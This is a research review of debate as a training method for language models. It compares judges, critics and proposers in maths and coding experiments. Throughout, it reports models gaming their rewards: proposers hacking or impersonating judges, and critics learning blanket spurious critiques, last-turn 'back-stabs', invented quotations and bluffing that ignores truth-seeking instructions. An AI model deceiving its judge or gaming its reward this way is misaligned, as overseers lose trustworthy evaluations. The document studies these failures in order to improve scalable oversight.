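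In another set of runs, the proposer's prompt told it to hide a subtle mistake in its solution and give a wrong final answer. It complied at first, sometimes clumsily. In one early transcript, it showed that its method failed in all five cases it tried but gave an answer anyway, and the judge ruled against it. In others, it wrote remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Accuracy began much lower than usual but rose during training to about the normal peak, both with and without a critic. The proposer had learned to ignore the instruction because solving the problem was an easier way to win. Debate again kept the judge more accurate than the baseline did.

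Kenton and colleagues also prompted the critic to argue for the wrong verdict in runs with the weakened judge. The proposer reached roughly its usual peak accuracy, but the judge did worse because the critic kept inventing errors and the judge believed it. They describe all of these runs as a mild test. A prompt is easy to override, and the runs do not show how debate would affect a model that had learned to deceive during earlier training.

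They then repeated the baseline and the verifiable-reward run on a random fifth of the training problems. Both learned faster but did worse on new problems. The gap between training and held-out reward widened a lot with verifiable rewards but only slightly in the baseline. Tricks that work on a judge therefore seem to carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. Kenton and colleagues explain that a judge's weaknesses may be the same whatever the question, while each kind of problem needs its own mathematics. If so, a few hackable problems could teach a model to hack the judge everywhere, and removing such problems from the training set would help only if nearly all of them were removed.

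### Two alternatives without a critic

Kenton and colleagues also tried two less resource-intensive ways to help the judge. In one, the judge compared two solutions to the same problem and picked the better one, which received a reward of 1 while the other received 0. They hoped that seeing a correct solution would make a wrong one less convincing, but the proposer hacked this judge faster than in a baseline with the same total number of judgments.

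One reason may be that the two solutions in a pair are often both right or both wrong. If 70% of solutions are right and the two in a pair are independent, both are right 49% of the time and both are wrong 9% of the time. In real pairs, the combined share is higher than 58%, because problems vary in difficulty. The judge must still pick a winner in these pairs, and correctness can't decide it, so much of the reward depends on style. Pairwise comparison is also constant-sum, so competition for a fixed reward was not enough to prevent hacking. Neither solution responds to the other, and nothing points out errors to the judge.

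In the other alternative, the proposer had to write its solution as short numbered steps, so that the judge could check them one at a time. Accuracy peaked lower than in the baseline and then fell faster. The format made solutions easier to check but did not protect the judge, which had become less likely to check them. Kenton and colleagues speculate that the format diverted the model's effort from the mathematics.

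### How strong the evidence is

The 45% estimate is sensitive to small errors because it is a ratio of two small differences. If debate's true peak were at the lower end of its interval and the other two peaks were unchanged, the share recovered would be 23%. If only the verifiable-reward peak were at the lower end of its interval, the share would be 66%. That peak also comes from a single run.

Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87%, but they acknowledge this is overconfident. The calculation treats every sampled answer as independent, although several answers come from the same problem and tend to be right or wrong together. It also selects each run's best stage using the same held-out problems that supply the score. This may slightly favour debate, because its curve stays near its peak for longer and so has more chances of a lucky high score.

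The debate figure pools four runs with different settings. Pooling is reasonable because the runs had similar peaks and training curves, and their agreement is some evidence that the result does not depend on one particular word limit. But seven runs are few for measuring when hacking begins. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs on coding tasks where models could cheat the tests. When they used five runs of a training set-up to predict the typical onset of hacking in five more runs of the same set-up, the prediction was off by 24% on average.

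The results also cover only competition mathematics. They do not show that the proposer's reasoning improved, because the check covered only final answers.

### Could slower training explain the stability?

The debate runs used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the model, and only about half of each batch trained the proposer's answers. If the proposer's progress is proportional to both quantities, which is a crude assumption, a complete debate run trains it only about as much as the first eighth of an equally long baseline run. The baseline's impersonation trick did not reach 90% of outputs until 30% of the way through its run, so a baseline trained slowly enough might also look stable.

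Other experiments support part of this explanation. Lyu and colleagues found that a trick took hold after the judge had rewarded it roughly 230 to 800 times. The number of steps this took was inversely proportional to the trick's exposure:

exposure = answers per step × how often the model uses the trick × how often the judge accepts it

Halving the number of proposer answers per step halves the judge's exposure to them, so it should roughly double the time before hacking begins, even if the critique has no effect on the judge. An effective critic also delays hacking through its effect on the judge, which is a real benefit of debate, but we can't distinguish the two causes just by measuring when hacking begins. Lyu and colleagues used one learning rate in all their runs, so their results don't show how much of the slowdown came from having fewer proposer answers.

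Deng and colleagues did vary the learning rate. With the same starting model, changing either the learning rate or the number of attempts per problem markedly shifted when hacking began, and more attempts could bring it earlier. Problem orders they selected to delay hacking postponed it by 97% on average compared with four ordinary orders. Their models cheated on code tests instead of persuading a judge, but the result shows that training can run nearly twice as long before hacking begins, even without a critic.

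Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prevented judge hacking without a critic by changing only the training algorithm. They trained a small model on grade-school mathematics against a model judge that had the correct answers. The model learned to fool the judge, and its true accuracy collapsed. Adding a penalty on the size of the gradient, which measures how sharply the reward changes as the model's weights change, prevented the collapse. The penalty steers training away from solutions whose reward depends on very precise settings of the weights.

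Slower training does not easily explain everything that Kenton and colleagues found. If debate were only a slowed-down baseline, its accuracy should follow the same curve more slowly and reach the same peak, but it peaked two points higher. Its accuracy also levelled off about 40% of the way through training. Under the crude assumption, that point corresponds to only 5% of a baseline run, so the assumption probably exaggerates the slowdown. However, a lower learning rate could also raise the peak by letting the model learn more mathematics before it discovers the tricks.

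The weakened-judge runs give mixed evidence. With a critique and no rebuttal, the weakened judge deteriorated much more than the normal judge did in the same form of debate, so debate training was fast enough for hacking to appear. But the ranking of the three conditions could also be explained by the share of the batch that trained the proposer's first answer, which was all of it without a critic, half with a critique, and one third with a critique and rebuttal. The last condition was the most stable, but it also trained the first answer least. Its higher accuracy is some evidence that the rebuttal helped, since slower training alone would not obviously produce better answers.

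Kenton and colleagues say in their post that a single model trained on the judge's verdicts learned to hack the judge in every set-up they tried. They do not say whether any of these used the reduced learning rate, and the paper reports no baseline at that setting. The missing control is a single-player run with a quarter of the learning rate and half the batch size, continued for about eight times as many steps. If its accuracy peaked near 72.6% and then fell, the higher peak and the stability seen with the critic would be due to the critic. If it levelled off near 74.7%, the slower training would be enough to explain both.

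## Whether the critic must itself be trained

A developer could leave the critic untrained, prompting an existing model to attack the proposer's answers and training only the proposer on the verdicts. A frozen critic is simpler to run, leaves the whole batch for training the proposer, and cannot learn new ways to fool the judge.

The drawback is that the proposer again faces a fixed target. Suppose the frozen critic answers solution x to question q with critique y with probability κ(y | q, x). The proposer's average reward is then

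R(q, x) = Σ κ(y | q, x) × H(q, x, y), summed over all critiques y

where H is now the share of the judge's votes that go to the proposer. Nothing on the right-hand side changes during training, so the frozen critic and the frozen judge act together as one more careful judge. The proposer can still learn to exploit whatever errors remain. In their post, Kenton and colleagues hypothesise that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward will find its flaws unless something in the training process prevents it. A critic that learns alongside the proposer might do so by exposing each new trick as it appears.

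### Best-of-n as a stand-in for training

In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), Arcadia Alignment studied the question without training any model. Best-of-n means sampling n answers and keeping the one the judge scores highest. A larger n optimizes harder for whatever the judge rewards, much as longer training does.

The effect of any n can be calculated from one pool of N scored answers. Rank them from 1 (lowest score) to N (highest), and draw n of them at random, allowing repeats. The chance that the answer of rank r is the best one drawn is

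P(r) = (r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

Here (r/N)ⁿ is the chance that no draw ranks above r, and ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ is the chance that every draw ranks below r. With four answers and n = 2, the chances from lowest to highest rank are 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16. With n = 10, the top answer wins 94% of the time.

Arcadia Alignment adds a critic by nesting this calculation. For each answer, the critic samples several critiques, and the judge scores the answer after reading each one. The same formula with the ranking reversed gives more weight to the critiques that lower the score most. The weighted average of these scores is the answer's value, which the proposer's best-of-n then uses. If the critic draws only one critique (m = 1), the value is a plain average. As m grows, the value approaches the score after the most damaging critique.

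An invented example has four answers with two critiques each:

| Answer | Correct? | Score from judge alone | Scores after the two critiques | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | 0.9 | 0.8 and 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.1 |
| B | Yes | 0.7 | 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| C | Yes | 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.3 |
| D | No | 0.2 | 0.1 and 0.0 | 0.05 | 0.0 |
| Accuracy at n = 10 | | 6% | | 94% | 99.9% |

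A random answer is right half the time. When the judge scores answers without critiques, best-of-10 selection raises the average score from 0.58 to 0.89 but cuts accuracy to 6%, because it nearly always picks A. Averaging the judge's scores over ordinary critiques is enough to rank B first. Using the most damaging critique instead also ranks C above A, but this can barely improve accuracy because B is already first.

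### No measurable gain from optimising the critic

The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for both debaters, Qwen3.6-35B as the judge, and 28 questions from LiveCodeBench (competitive programming), ARC-AGI-1 (puzzles about transforming coloured grids) and miniF2F-Lean (theorems to prove in the proof checker Lean). Arcadia Alignment picked questions that Sonnet answered correctly more than 5% but at most 60% of the time. For each question, it generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques per solution and 20 rebuttals per critique, at a cost of about $500. The judge answered only "yes" or "no", and its score was the probability it gave to "yes".

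When the proposer faced the judge alone, more optimisation on LiveCodeBench raised its win rate and lowered its accuracy. On ARC-AGI the same procedure raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points, so the judge was easier to hack on some tasks than on others. Adding an unoptimised critic reversed the loss of accuracy on LiveCodeBench, and on Lean it lowered win rates and raised accuracy. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI, but on Lean it lowered accuracy and raised the proposer's win rate, which is the pattern of the proposer hacking the judge.

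Optimising the critic made essentially no difference to average accuracy in any of the three domains, and optimising the rebuttal did not help either. The pattern was similar with other debaters and judges, and on 30 questions chosen at random from those Sonnet got right only some of the time. On LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI, debate did better than a proposer with an equally large thinking budget, so extra text alone does not explain the critic's benefit there. On Lean, the extra thinking helped more than debate did.

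The effect of optimising the critic varied between questions, which the averages do not show. It helped on five of the ten LiveCodeBench questions, because the stronger critiques included a specific input on which the program failed. It hurt on another question, because even the strongest critique did not include such an input.

In one of the five, best-of-n selected a critique for its effect on the judge even though its arithmetic was wrong. The proposer had guessed a formula for the average number of moves a random walk needs to visit every point of a star-shaped network. A weak critique tried several small cases, concluded that the formula matched each of them, and left the proposer with a 59% chance of winning. The selected critique considered a centre with two neighbours, where the formula gives 6, and asserted that the right value is 4. The judge's score fell to zero. This verdict was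 correct, because the formula is wrong there, but the right value is 5: one move to reach the first neighbour and an average of four more to reach the other. The weak critique had tried the same case and miscalculated the value as 6.

### Frozen critics in actual training

Kenton and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, that training the critic together with the proposer is essential. In preliminary experiments, they trained the proposer against frozen critics, using models accessed through an API, and the proposer did no better than the single-player baseline, or did worse. They report these experiments in a single sentence, without curves or settings, so they are much weaker evidence than the main result.

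*RLAC* (2025) compares frozen and trained critics in more detail. In its method, reinforcement learning with an adversarial critic, the critic names one likely fault in an output, such as a false statement or a test that a program would fail. An external validator then checks the claim. If the fault is real, the critic gets the reward. Otherwise, the model that produced the output gets it.

In the programming experiment, the share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, as the other model learned to avoid the faults the critic usually looked for. The trained critic's share stayed above 39%. The other model's score rose from 91.5% to 92.1% with the frozen critic and to 93.3% with the trained one, a difference of only two problems on a benchmark of 164.

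The same study trained a model to write short biographies. Judged only by the percentage of facts that were correct, the frozen critic was slightly better than the trained one (82.5% versus 81.7%). But with the frozen critic, the model learned to state less, and its average number of correct facts per biography fell from 19.6 before training to 17.8. With the trained critic, the average rose to 21.6.

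*No More Stale Feedback* (2026) describes a similar decline for critics that advise an agent on how to improve. Freezing the critic reduced final performance in all four environments. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the agent with a frozen critic looked strong early on, but its progress then slowed and the agent with a trained critic overtook it. The agent's later errors were subtler, and the frozen critic's advice fitted them less well.

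The critic in these two studies has no judge to deceive. The studies therefore show that training helps the critic keep up with new errors, but they don't test the risk that it learns to bluff.

### Why the findings differ

Best-of-n treats each question separately, so it carries nothing learned on one question over to the next. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that training could favour a trick that fools the judge on every question, and that its method cannot detect this. The formula also limits how far behaviour can shift. Each answer in the pool starts with probability 1/N, and P(r) is at most n/N, so best-of-10 can make an answer at most ten times as likely. A trick found in one answer in a thousand could therefore rise to at most one in a hundred. But when Kenton and colleagues actually trained a single-player proposer, it came to impersonate the judge or critic in almost all its outputs.

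Arcadia Alignment replies that the pressure was strong enough to matter, since win rates rose by more than 20 points and the LiveCodeBench proposer overfit to the judge. This is a good answer for the judge alone. But with an unoptimised critic present, accuracy was still rising or near its ceiling at the highest settings, and the proposer had not clearly begun to exploit the critic, so an optimised critic had little exploitation to correct. A frozen critic could look sufficient in this test and still fail later in training, as the one in WebShop did.

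The unoptimised critic was also better than a single prompted critique, because its value for each answer was an average over 50 critiques. A follow-up analysis posted under the study found that averaging over ordinary critiques had a large effect, while picking the most damaging one had very little, except on LiveCodeBench with a rebuttal. Kenton and colleagues used one critique per sampled solution in their training runs. This difference probably explains only part of the disagreement, since training averages out some of the noise from single critiques over many updates.

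The judge's one-word answers are a less likely explanation. When Arcadia Alignment let the judge reason on LiveCodeBench and sampled it eight times per transcript, the only notable change was higher accuracy without a critic. The critics' lack of hidden reasoning, a choice made to save money, may have mattered more. They often listed and withdrew several supposed flaws before reaching a real one, and by then the judge had reason to distrust them. Training could teach a critic with hidden reasoning to present only the real flaw, but best-of-n can only choose among the critiques it samples.

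The critics' instructions may also have differed. Arcadia Alignment forbade its critic to concede. If the frozen critics of Kenton and colleagues used the prompt that told them to confirm correct solutions, they may have failed because they were not aggressive enough, which a different prompt could fix without any training.

Training speed complicates Kenton and colleagues' main comparison and may matter here too. If their proposer trained faster against the frozen critic than against the trained one, that alone would have made it hack the judge sooner.

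The subject matter explains less, because the frozen critic in *RLAC* lost ground on programming, one of the domains where Arcadia Alignment found a fixed critic sufficient. Sample size matters more, because Arcadia Alignment's estimates depend on fewer critiques as m increases and so get noisier, and it does not claim to have ruled out a modest benefit or harm. A prompted critic probably gives most of the protection at first and less as the proposer adapts to it, but no published experiment shows how long the adaptation takes when a judge decides the reward.

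### When a critique helps a weak judge

A critique protects the reward only if it improves the verdict, whether or not the critic is trained. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested when critiques do this in one-off debates on programming problems and on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of grid puzzles. The critic first decided whether it agreed with the proposer's answer and then argued for that view.

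The study scores judges by macro-F1. For each class of answer, correct and incorrect, F1 combines precision P (how often the judge is right when it assigns that label) with recall R (how many answers of that class it finds):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores, so a judge that accepts everything scores badly even if most answers are right. The table compares judges that saw only the answer, as in the single-player baseline, with judges that also saw one critique. "Checked" is the share of correct verdicts in a reviewed sample where the judge had worked through the problem itself.

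| Task | Debater | Judge | Macro-F1, answer only | Macro-F1, one critique | Checked, answer only | Checked, one critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.66 | 0.85 | 94% | 97% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.72 | 0.90 | 78% | 100% |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 98% | 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.79 | 0.77 | 67% | 16% |
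| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.73 | 0.75 | 61% | 25% |

The critique helped the top three judges a lot and had no clear effect on the other two. According to the study, a critique helps only if the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the critique rather than just summarising it. In the bottom two pairs, the critic was not measurably better than the judge, and the judge checked less when it had a critique. Because the two conditions failed together, and in only two pairs, the experiment cannot show how much each one matters.

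Separate evidence supports the first condition. Replacing the 35B judge with the 122B model raised macro-F1 without a critique from 0.66 to 0.80, but macro-F1 with a critique stayed at 0.85. The critique improved the weaker judge's score by about 19 points and the stronger judge's by 5, because the stronger judge could already catch many of the same errors.

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) added mathematics problems and cast some doubt on how well the judges check. On code, the 35B judge's recall was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. This is partly because critics tend to be wrong on harder questions, but the authors suspect that the judge mostly accepts the critic's view without checking it. Even a judge that works through a problem can be led to the critic's conclusion.

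This matters for training because the critic in these experiments was free to agree. A commenter on the post objected that the set-up was closer to an elaborate grader than to adversarial debate, and Elasky and colleagues accepted that it was not adversarial. When a capable critic can agree or disagree, which it chooses is good evidence. Constant-sum training teaches the critic to stop conceding, which removes that evidence. Only a judge that examines the argument can then benefit from a trained critic.

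Human judges may be better able to do this. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, debate raised people's accuracy but had mixed effects on model judges. A single adviser arguing for one answer left people's accuracy roughly unchanged, at 51% before and 49% after.

### Critics trained on the true answers

Kenton and colleagues trained only the critic, using a frozen set of solutions written by Gemini 2.5 Flash and the true answers to set its reward. One version rewarded the critic for correctly classifying each solution as right or wrong. The other rewarded it when the frozen judge reached the correct verdict after reading what the critic wrote.

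The critic learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones reasonably well, including on held-out problems, but it improved only slowly at bringing the judge to the correct verdict. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's votes may be too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may revise its first impression too rarely. The rewards for the two tasks measure different things, so comparing their curves cannot show how much of the critic's knowledge failed to reach the judge.

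The persuasion task was also broader than the critic's usual role, because the critic had to defend right answers as well as attack wrong ones. Kenton and colleagues think learning to lead a judge to the truth is much harder than learning to point out mistakes or exploit the judge's blind spots. If so, a critic trained only on verdicts may learn to exploit those blind spots well before it learns to explain difficult errors.

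## How the critic learns to hack the judge

The critic earns reward whenever the judge rejects an answer, even a correct one. Suppose the proposer is right 70% of the time. Leaving aside the judge's unprompted mistakes, a critic that only points out real errors can win at most 30% of its debates. To win more, it must persuade the judge to reject correct answers. If the proposer is right 90% of the time, that limit falls to 10%, so the critic has more to gain from misleading the judge as the proposer improves.

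The critic also benefits from going second. It can choose an attack that suits the solution it has read, while the proposer has to write a solution that will survive any attack. Kenton and colleagues think this gave the critic a clear advantage in their experiments. When the debate has no rebuttal, the critic also has the last word, so the proposer can't tell the judge that an objection is false.

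### A critic that attacks everything

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) reported the clearest case of a critic learning to hack the judge, in *RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, an open-weight model, as both proposer and critic on the harder problems in MATH, a collection of competition questions. The judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, in one set of runs and the same Qwen model in another.

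The experiments used two forms of debate. The two-turn form has a proposal and a critique. The four-turn form adds a rebuttal by the proposer and a final response by the critic, so the critic speaks last in both. Each piece of generated text was limited to 768 tokens. A training step used 512 debates, eight on each of 64 problems, and 100 steps of the four-turn form cost about $250. The experiments also included a single-player baseline and a run with verifiable rewards for comparison.

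Proposer accuracy rose in every run. With the Llama judge, both forms of debate did better than the baseline and worse than verifiable rewards, as the researchers had hoped. With the Qwen judge, the four conditions were hard to tell apart. That judge could already classify solutions almost perfectly at the start of training, so a critic could add little.

Meanwhile, the Llama judge's accuracy in the four-turn run dropped sharply after the first 50 steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct answers. The Qwen judge deteriorated in the same way, but more slowly and less severely. The proposer kept improving even though the judge was likely to reject its correct answers.

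The transcripts explain the rejections. The critic had learned to condemn every proposal in strong, emotive language, repeating that it was incomplete or fell short of a full proof. Wells and colleagues call these spurious critiques. In the four-turn form, the critic also learned a tactic they call a back-stab, in which it first wrote that the proposal appeared correct and then declared it "INCORRECT" in the final turn. This probably works because the proposer has nothing to rebut until the final turn, when it can no longer reply. The critic learned these tactics even though the debaters' prompts included a note about seeking the truth.

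Wells and colleagues attribute the critic's hacking more to the rules of the debate than to the particular models. The rules always reward the critic for a rejection and never for honesty, and both forms of debate give it the last word. Wells and colleagues expect similar behaviour from other models and on other tasks.

Wells and colleagues' evidence on accuracy is weaker than their evidence on hacking. The curves come from a single random seed, and the researchers had put more work into the debate prompts than the baseline prompts, which may have favoured debate. That bias would not have produced the hacking, which they did not want to find. Kenton and colleagues add that the starting model had nearly mastered this dataset, and they think this is why Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. Some of the rise in accuracy may therefore come from the model learning to fit its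 reasoning into the limit, which even a poor reward might teach.

### Emphasis, nitpicks and invented quotations

With the normal judge, the critic trained by Kenton and colleagues pointed out real gaps but also complained about ambiguities in the problem, such as whether the numbers had to be real or could be complex. These complaints won some of the judge's eight votes but rarely a majority. They were still worth making, because a critic that wins two of the eight votes earns a reward of 0.25, while one that concedes that an answer is right can expect almost none.

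At a word limit of 150, the highest tested, the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the debate. It wrote in bold type and capital letters and insisted that the judge had to reject the solution because of a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". Proposer accuracy still remained stable in these runs.

One transcript shows a bluff that failed. The problem asks for every x that makes log₂ x, 1 + log₄ x and log₈ 4x consecutive terms of a geometric sequence. The proposer wrote y for log₂ x and used the rule that the middle term squared equals the product of the other two. This gave y² − 4y − 12 = 0 and the correct answers, 64 and 1/4. The proposer also checked separately what happens if the first term is zero. The critic called this approach contradictory and said the proposer hadn't shown that these were the only solutions. The judge reworked the algebra and rejected the objection.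 The critic missed the more arguable point that when x is 1/4, the terms are −2, 0 and 0, and some definitions of a geometric sequence do not allow zeros.

Bluffs worked much better on the judge that Kenton and colleagues had deliberately weakened. Against this judge, the critic seldom discussed the mathematics. It routinely made up quotations and attributed them to the proposer, or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem. Its valid critiques were mostly about copying mistakes. Debate depends on the judge checking specific claims, but this judge was easily persuaded and failed to check even claims that required no mathematics, such as invented quotations it could have looked for in the solution.

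Instructions did little to prevent any of this. The default prompt told the critic that its first duty was to the truth and that misleading the judge would be a failure of its role. The judge's prompt told it to ignore persuasive language and warned that the critic was instructed to find flaws even in correct solutions. But training rewarded the critic for disregarding its prompt, and the weakened judge didn't follow its own prompt well enough.

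Kenton and colleagues limited the length of critiques, which kept these tactics from doing much damage with the normal judge. They believe that without a restriction like this, debate training will by default produce a critic that hacks the judge.

### The case for tolerating a harsh judge

Developers plan to deploy only the proposer's first turn, so a dishonest critic matters only if it makes the proposer worse. Arcadia Alignment points out that the proposer's accuracy can rise even if the judge's does not, as long as the judge's scores are informative on average. Critic hacking makes the judge reject right answers. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, this error only withholds a reward, while accepting a wrong answer teaches a model that flawed reasoning is fine.

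To see how far this argument holds, suppose half of the proposer's answers are right and the judge votes once on each. At first the judge accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. After the critic learns to bluff, the judge accepts 10% of right answers and 2% of wrong ones.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 0.30 | 0.02 |
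| Gap | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Share of accepted answers that are right | 73% | 83% |
| Judge MCC | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Groups of eight answers with none accepted | 0.2% | 61% |

Right answers still earn more than wrong ones, so training still pushes the proposer toward right answers. An accepted answer is even more likely to be right than before. But acceptances are now rare, and the gap in average reward has shrunk from 0.50 to 0.08, which chance variation in the votes can hide much more easily.

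Many training algorithms sample several answers to the same question and learn from the differences between their rewards. If the judge rejects every answer in a group, the rewards are all the same and the proposer learns nothing from that group. In the example, this happens in 61% of groups of eight (last row), assuming the eight outcomes are independent. Averaging several votes per answer, as Kenton and colleagues do, would reduce the number of such groups but would not widen the gap.

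*Rate or Fate?* (2026) gives a formula for the strength of the remaining signal. It applies to algorithms that subtract the group's average reward from each reward and divide the result by the standard deviation. The number this produces is called the advantage, and it determines how strongly an answer influences the update. If the judge's error rates depend only on whether an answer is right, the average advantage of right answers exceeds that of wrong answers by

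signal = J / σ, where J = TPR − FPR and σ = √(b(1 − b))

Here b is again the share of answers the judge accepts. In the example, the signal falls from about 1.01 to 0.34, a threefold drop instead of a sixfold one, because dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies small differences. If J were negative, the proposer would learn to give wrong answers.

Combining this with the earlier formula for MCC gives

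signal = judge MCC / √(a(1 − a))

where a is proposer accuracy. For a given level of accuracy, the signal is therefore proportional to judge MCC, and a fall in MCC weakens learning equally whichever debater caused it. Wells and colleagues subtracted the average but did not divide by the standard deviation, so in their set-up the example's signal would have shrunk by the full factor of six.

### What a harsh judge costs

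Several experiments have tested the effect of rejecting correct answers, though mostly with one model and no critic. *TinyV* (2025) found that when answer-checking programs rejected some correct mathematical answers, training was less efficient, especially early on, because the model had fewer examples to learn from.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) describes a more extreme test, in which the checker rejected every answer written in English, and so at first rejected nearly all correct answers. A Qwen model then learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at the task, so the false rejections only delayed learning. But if a checker rejects everything in some subject, a model gets no useful signal there and can at best stay at the same level.

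This moderately supports the tolerant view, but both models improved only after adopting an odd habit that satisfied the checker. If a critic calls every proof incomplete, the proposer might similarly learn to pad its solutions, and users would receive the padding. Unlike a fixed checker, a critic can also change its attack once the proposer has adapted.

Developers can partly correct for known error rates. In one experiment, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) randomly switched the reward for 10% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. Two methods of correcting for these errors brought Qwen and Llama models close to the results of training on clean rewards. One of them replaces each reward R with

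(R − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the harsh-judge example, this would turn an acceptance into 12.25 and a rejection into −0.25. The average gap between right and wrong answers would return to 1, but the random variation would grow by the same factor. The method also requires knowing the error rates, which change during debate training as the critic learns.

Evidence from debate is mixed on how much critic hacking harms the proposer. The proposer trained by Wells and colleagues kept improving while the judge rejected its right answers. Kenton and colleagues found that their proposer reached roughly its usual peak against a critic instructed to mislead the weakened judge. But they also report that proposer accuracy collapsed in preliminary runs without a limit on the critic's length. A training signal that weakly favours right answers should slow or stop learning, so it does not by itself explain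 the collapse. The judge may have begun to favour wrong answers, or training the critic may have damaged the proposer. Kenton and colleagues do not say which, and nobody has established how much critic hacking a proposer can withstand.

Training the critic could damage the proposer because one set of weights plays both roles. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the two roles may interfere with each other's learning, and note that separate weights would double the memory needed. The proposer might also pick up the critic's dishonesty. Kenton and colleagues want debate because, they argue, a model rewarded often enough for getting around its users' intentions could come to act as if the ends justify the means. Their argument also applies to a critic that wins by inventing quotations, since it is being rewarded for deception and users will get the same weights.

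There is little sign of such a transfer so far. Late in training, the proposer still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed, but the single-player baseline learned both habits without a critic. The proposer's rebuttals to the weakened judge became as emphatic as the critic's attacks, but the proposer had its own incentive to write that way, so this doesn't show that the habit spread between roles. A direct test would compare shared weights with separate ones and examine the trained model's honesty outside debates, but neither Kenton and colleagues nor Wells and colleagues report one.

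The remaining objection is that developers may not notice the problem. Without known answers, they cannot measure how often the judge rejects correct answers. They can see the acceptance rate fall, but that might be because the critic has become better at finding real errors. Wells and colleagues point out that a training set could include some questions with known answers for periodic checks. These checks would reveal critic hacking on those questions. No one has tested whether they would also reveal it on questions of taste or open-ended research, where bluffing may be easier.

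Debate researchers see reasons both to tolerate this hacking and to worry about it. Wells and colleagues say that a declining judge may be acceptable if only the proposals matter, but also that the hacking may be their most important observation. Kenton and colleagues accept a critic that lies, and see some benefit in forcing the proposer to write an overwhelmingly convincing solution. But they also say that the critic's behaviour does not inspire confidence, and list it among the main problems for future work.

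### Changing the turns and payoffs

Wells and colleagues suggest two fixes, one of which is to penalize the critic heavily whenever the proposer can show that a critique is spurious. They have not reported trying this penalty, and they don't know whether such changes will make the game robust or just expose subtler failures.

Penalising spurious critiques requires somebody to decide which ones are spurious. If the same judge decides, the penalty depends on the judgement that the critic has already learned to exploit. Suppose a win scores 1, a bluff wins 60% of the time, and the judge recognises it as spurious 20% of the time. The penalty must then be more than 3 to give bluffing a negative expected score, since 0.6 − 0.2 × 3 = 0. But if a valid critique wins 70% of the time and the proposer persuades the judge that it is spurious the other 30%, its expected score with a penalty of 3 is 0.7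 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so the critic does better to stay silent about a real error.

The proposer would also have a reason to call every critique spurious. The critic could respond by making its objections vague, because the claim that a proof is incomplete is much harder to refute than a false claim about line 4.

Their other suggestion is to have both debaters write their final statements without seeing each other's. This would take away the critic's last word and make the back-stab less effective, but the critic would still see the solution before its first attack. It would also let either debater save a false claim for the final statement, where the other cannot answer it. A rule against new claims would help only if the judge enforced it. The judge also has to read one statement before the other, so a fair version would vary their order.

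*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* already uses simultaneous turns in its one-off debates. Its results don't show whether simultaneity helps, because it didn't compare simultaneous with alternating turns and the critic was free to agree. No published training experiment has tested the change.

Researchers have tested rebuttals more than any other change. In Kenton and colleagues' training runs, a rebuttal helped the weakened judge stay accurate but made no difference to the normal judge. In one-off debates, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that removing rebuttals had no measurable effect. On the programming questions in Arcadia Alignment's best-of-n experiment, selecting stronger critiques was useless or harmful without a rebuttal and seemed to help slightly with one, though that slight benefit was within the sampling noise.

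A rebuttal gives the proposer the last word, so it can make false claims that nobody will answer. This may explain why rebuttals raised the proposer's win rate and lowered its accuracy on Arcadia Alignment's formal proofs. Adding another turn for the critic returns the advantage to the critic. The four-turn debates of Wells and colleagues contain a rebuttal, and the critic learned to wait until the rebuttal was over. Who speaks last may therefore matter more than the number of turns, but no experiment has varied only the last speaker.

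Allowing draws would give the critic an alternative to bluffing against a correct answer. In preliminary experiments, Kenton and colleagues found that debates with draws matched the single-player baseline or did worse. They give no details of the rules or the results.

Arithmetic suggests one reason. Suppose the critic can claim a draw at any time, and a draw gives each side 0.5. With the error rates from the start of the earlier example, an attack on a right answer wins only 20% of the time, so the critic takes the draw. An attack on a wrong answer wins 70% of the time, so it attacks. Right answers now get 0.5 instead of 0.8, while wrong ones still get 0.3. The gap shrinks from 0.5 to 0.2, so the rule weakens the signal while the judge is still reliable. Once the critic has hacked the judge and beats right answers 90% of the time, it has no reason to take a draw, and the rule has no effect.

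Elasky and colleagues plan to test a related scheme. When the debaters disagree, one gains and the other loses as usual. When they agree, both lose reward if they are wrong and earn nothing if they are right. Applying that penalty requires knowing the true answer. Without the penalty, a critic could avoid all risk by agreeing every time, and the proposer would earn nothing for a right answer that the critic accepted.

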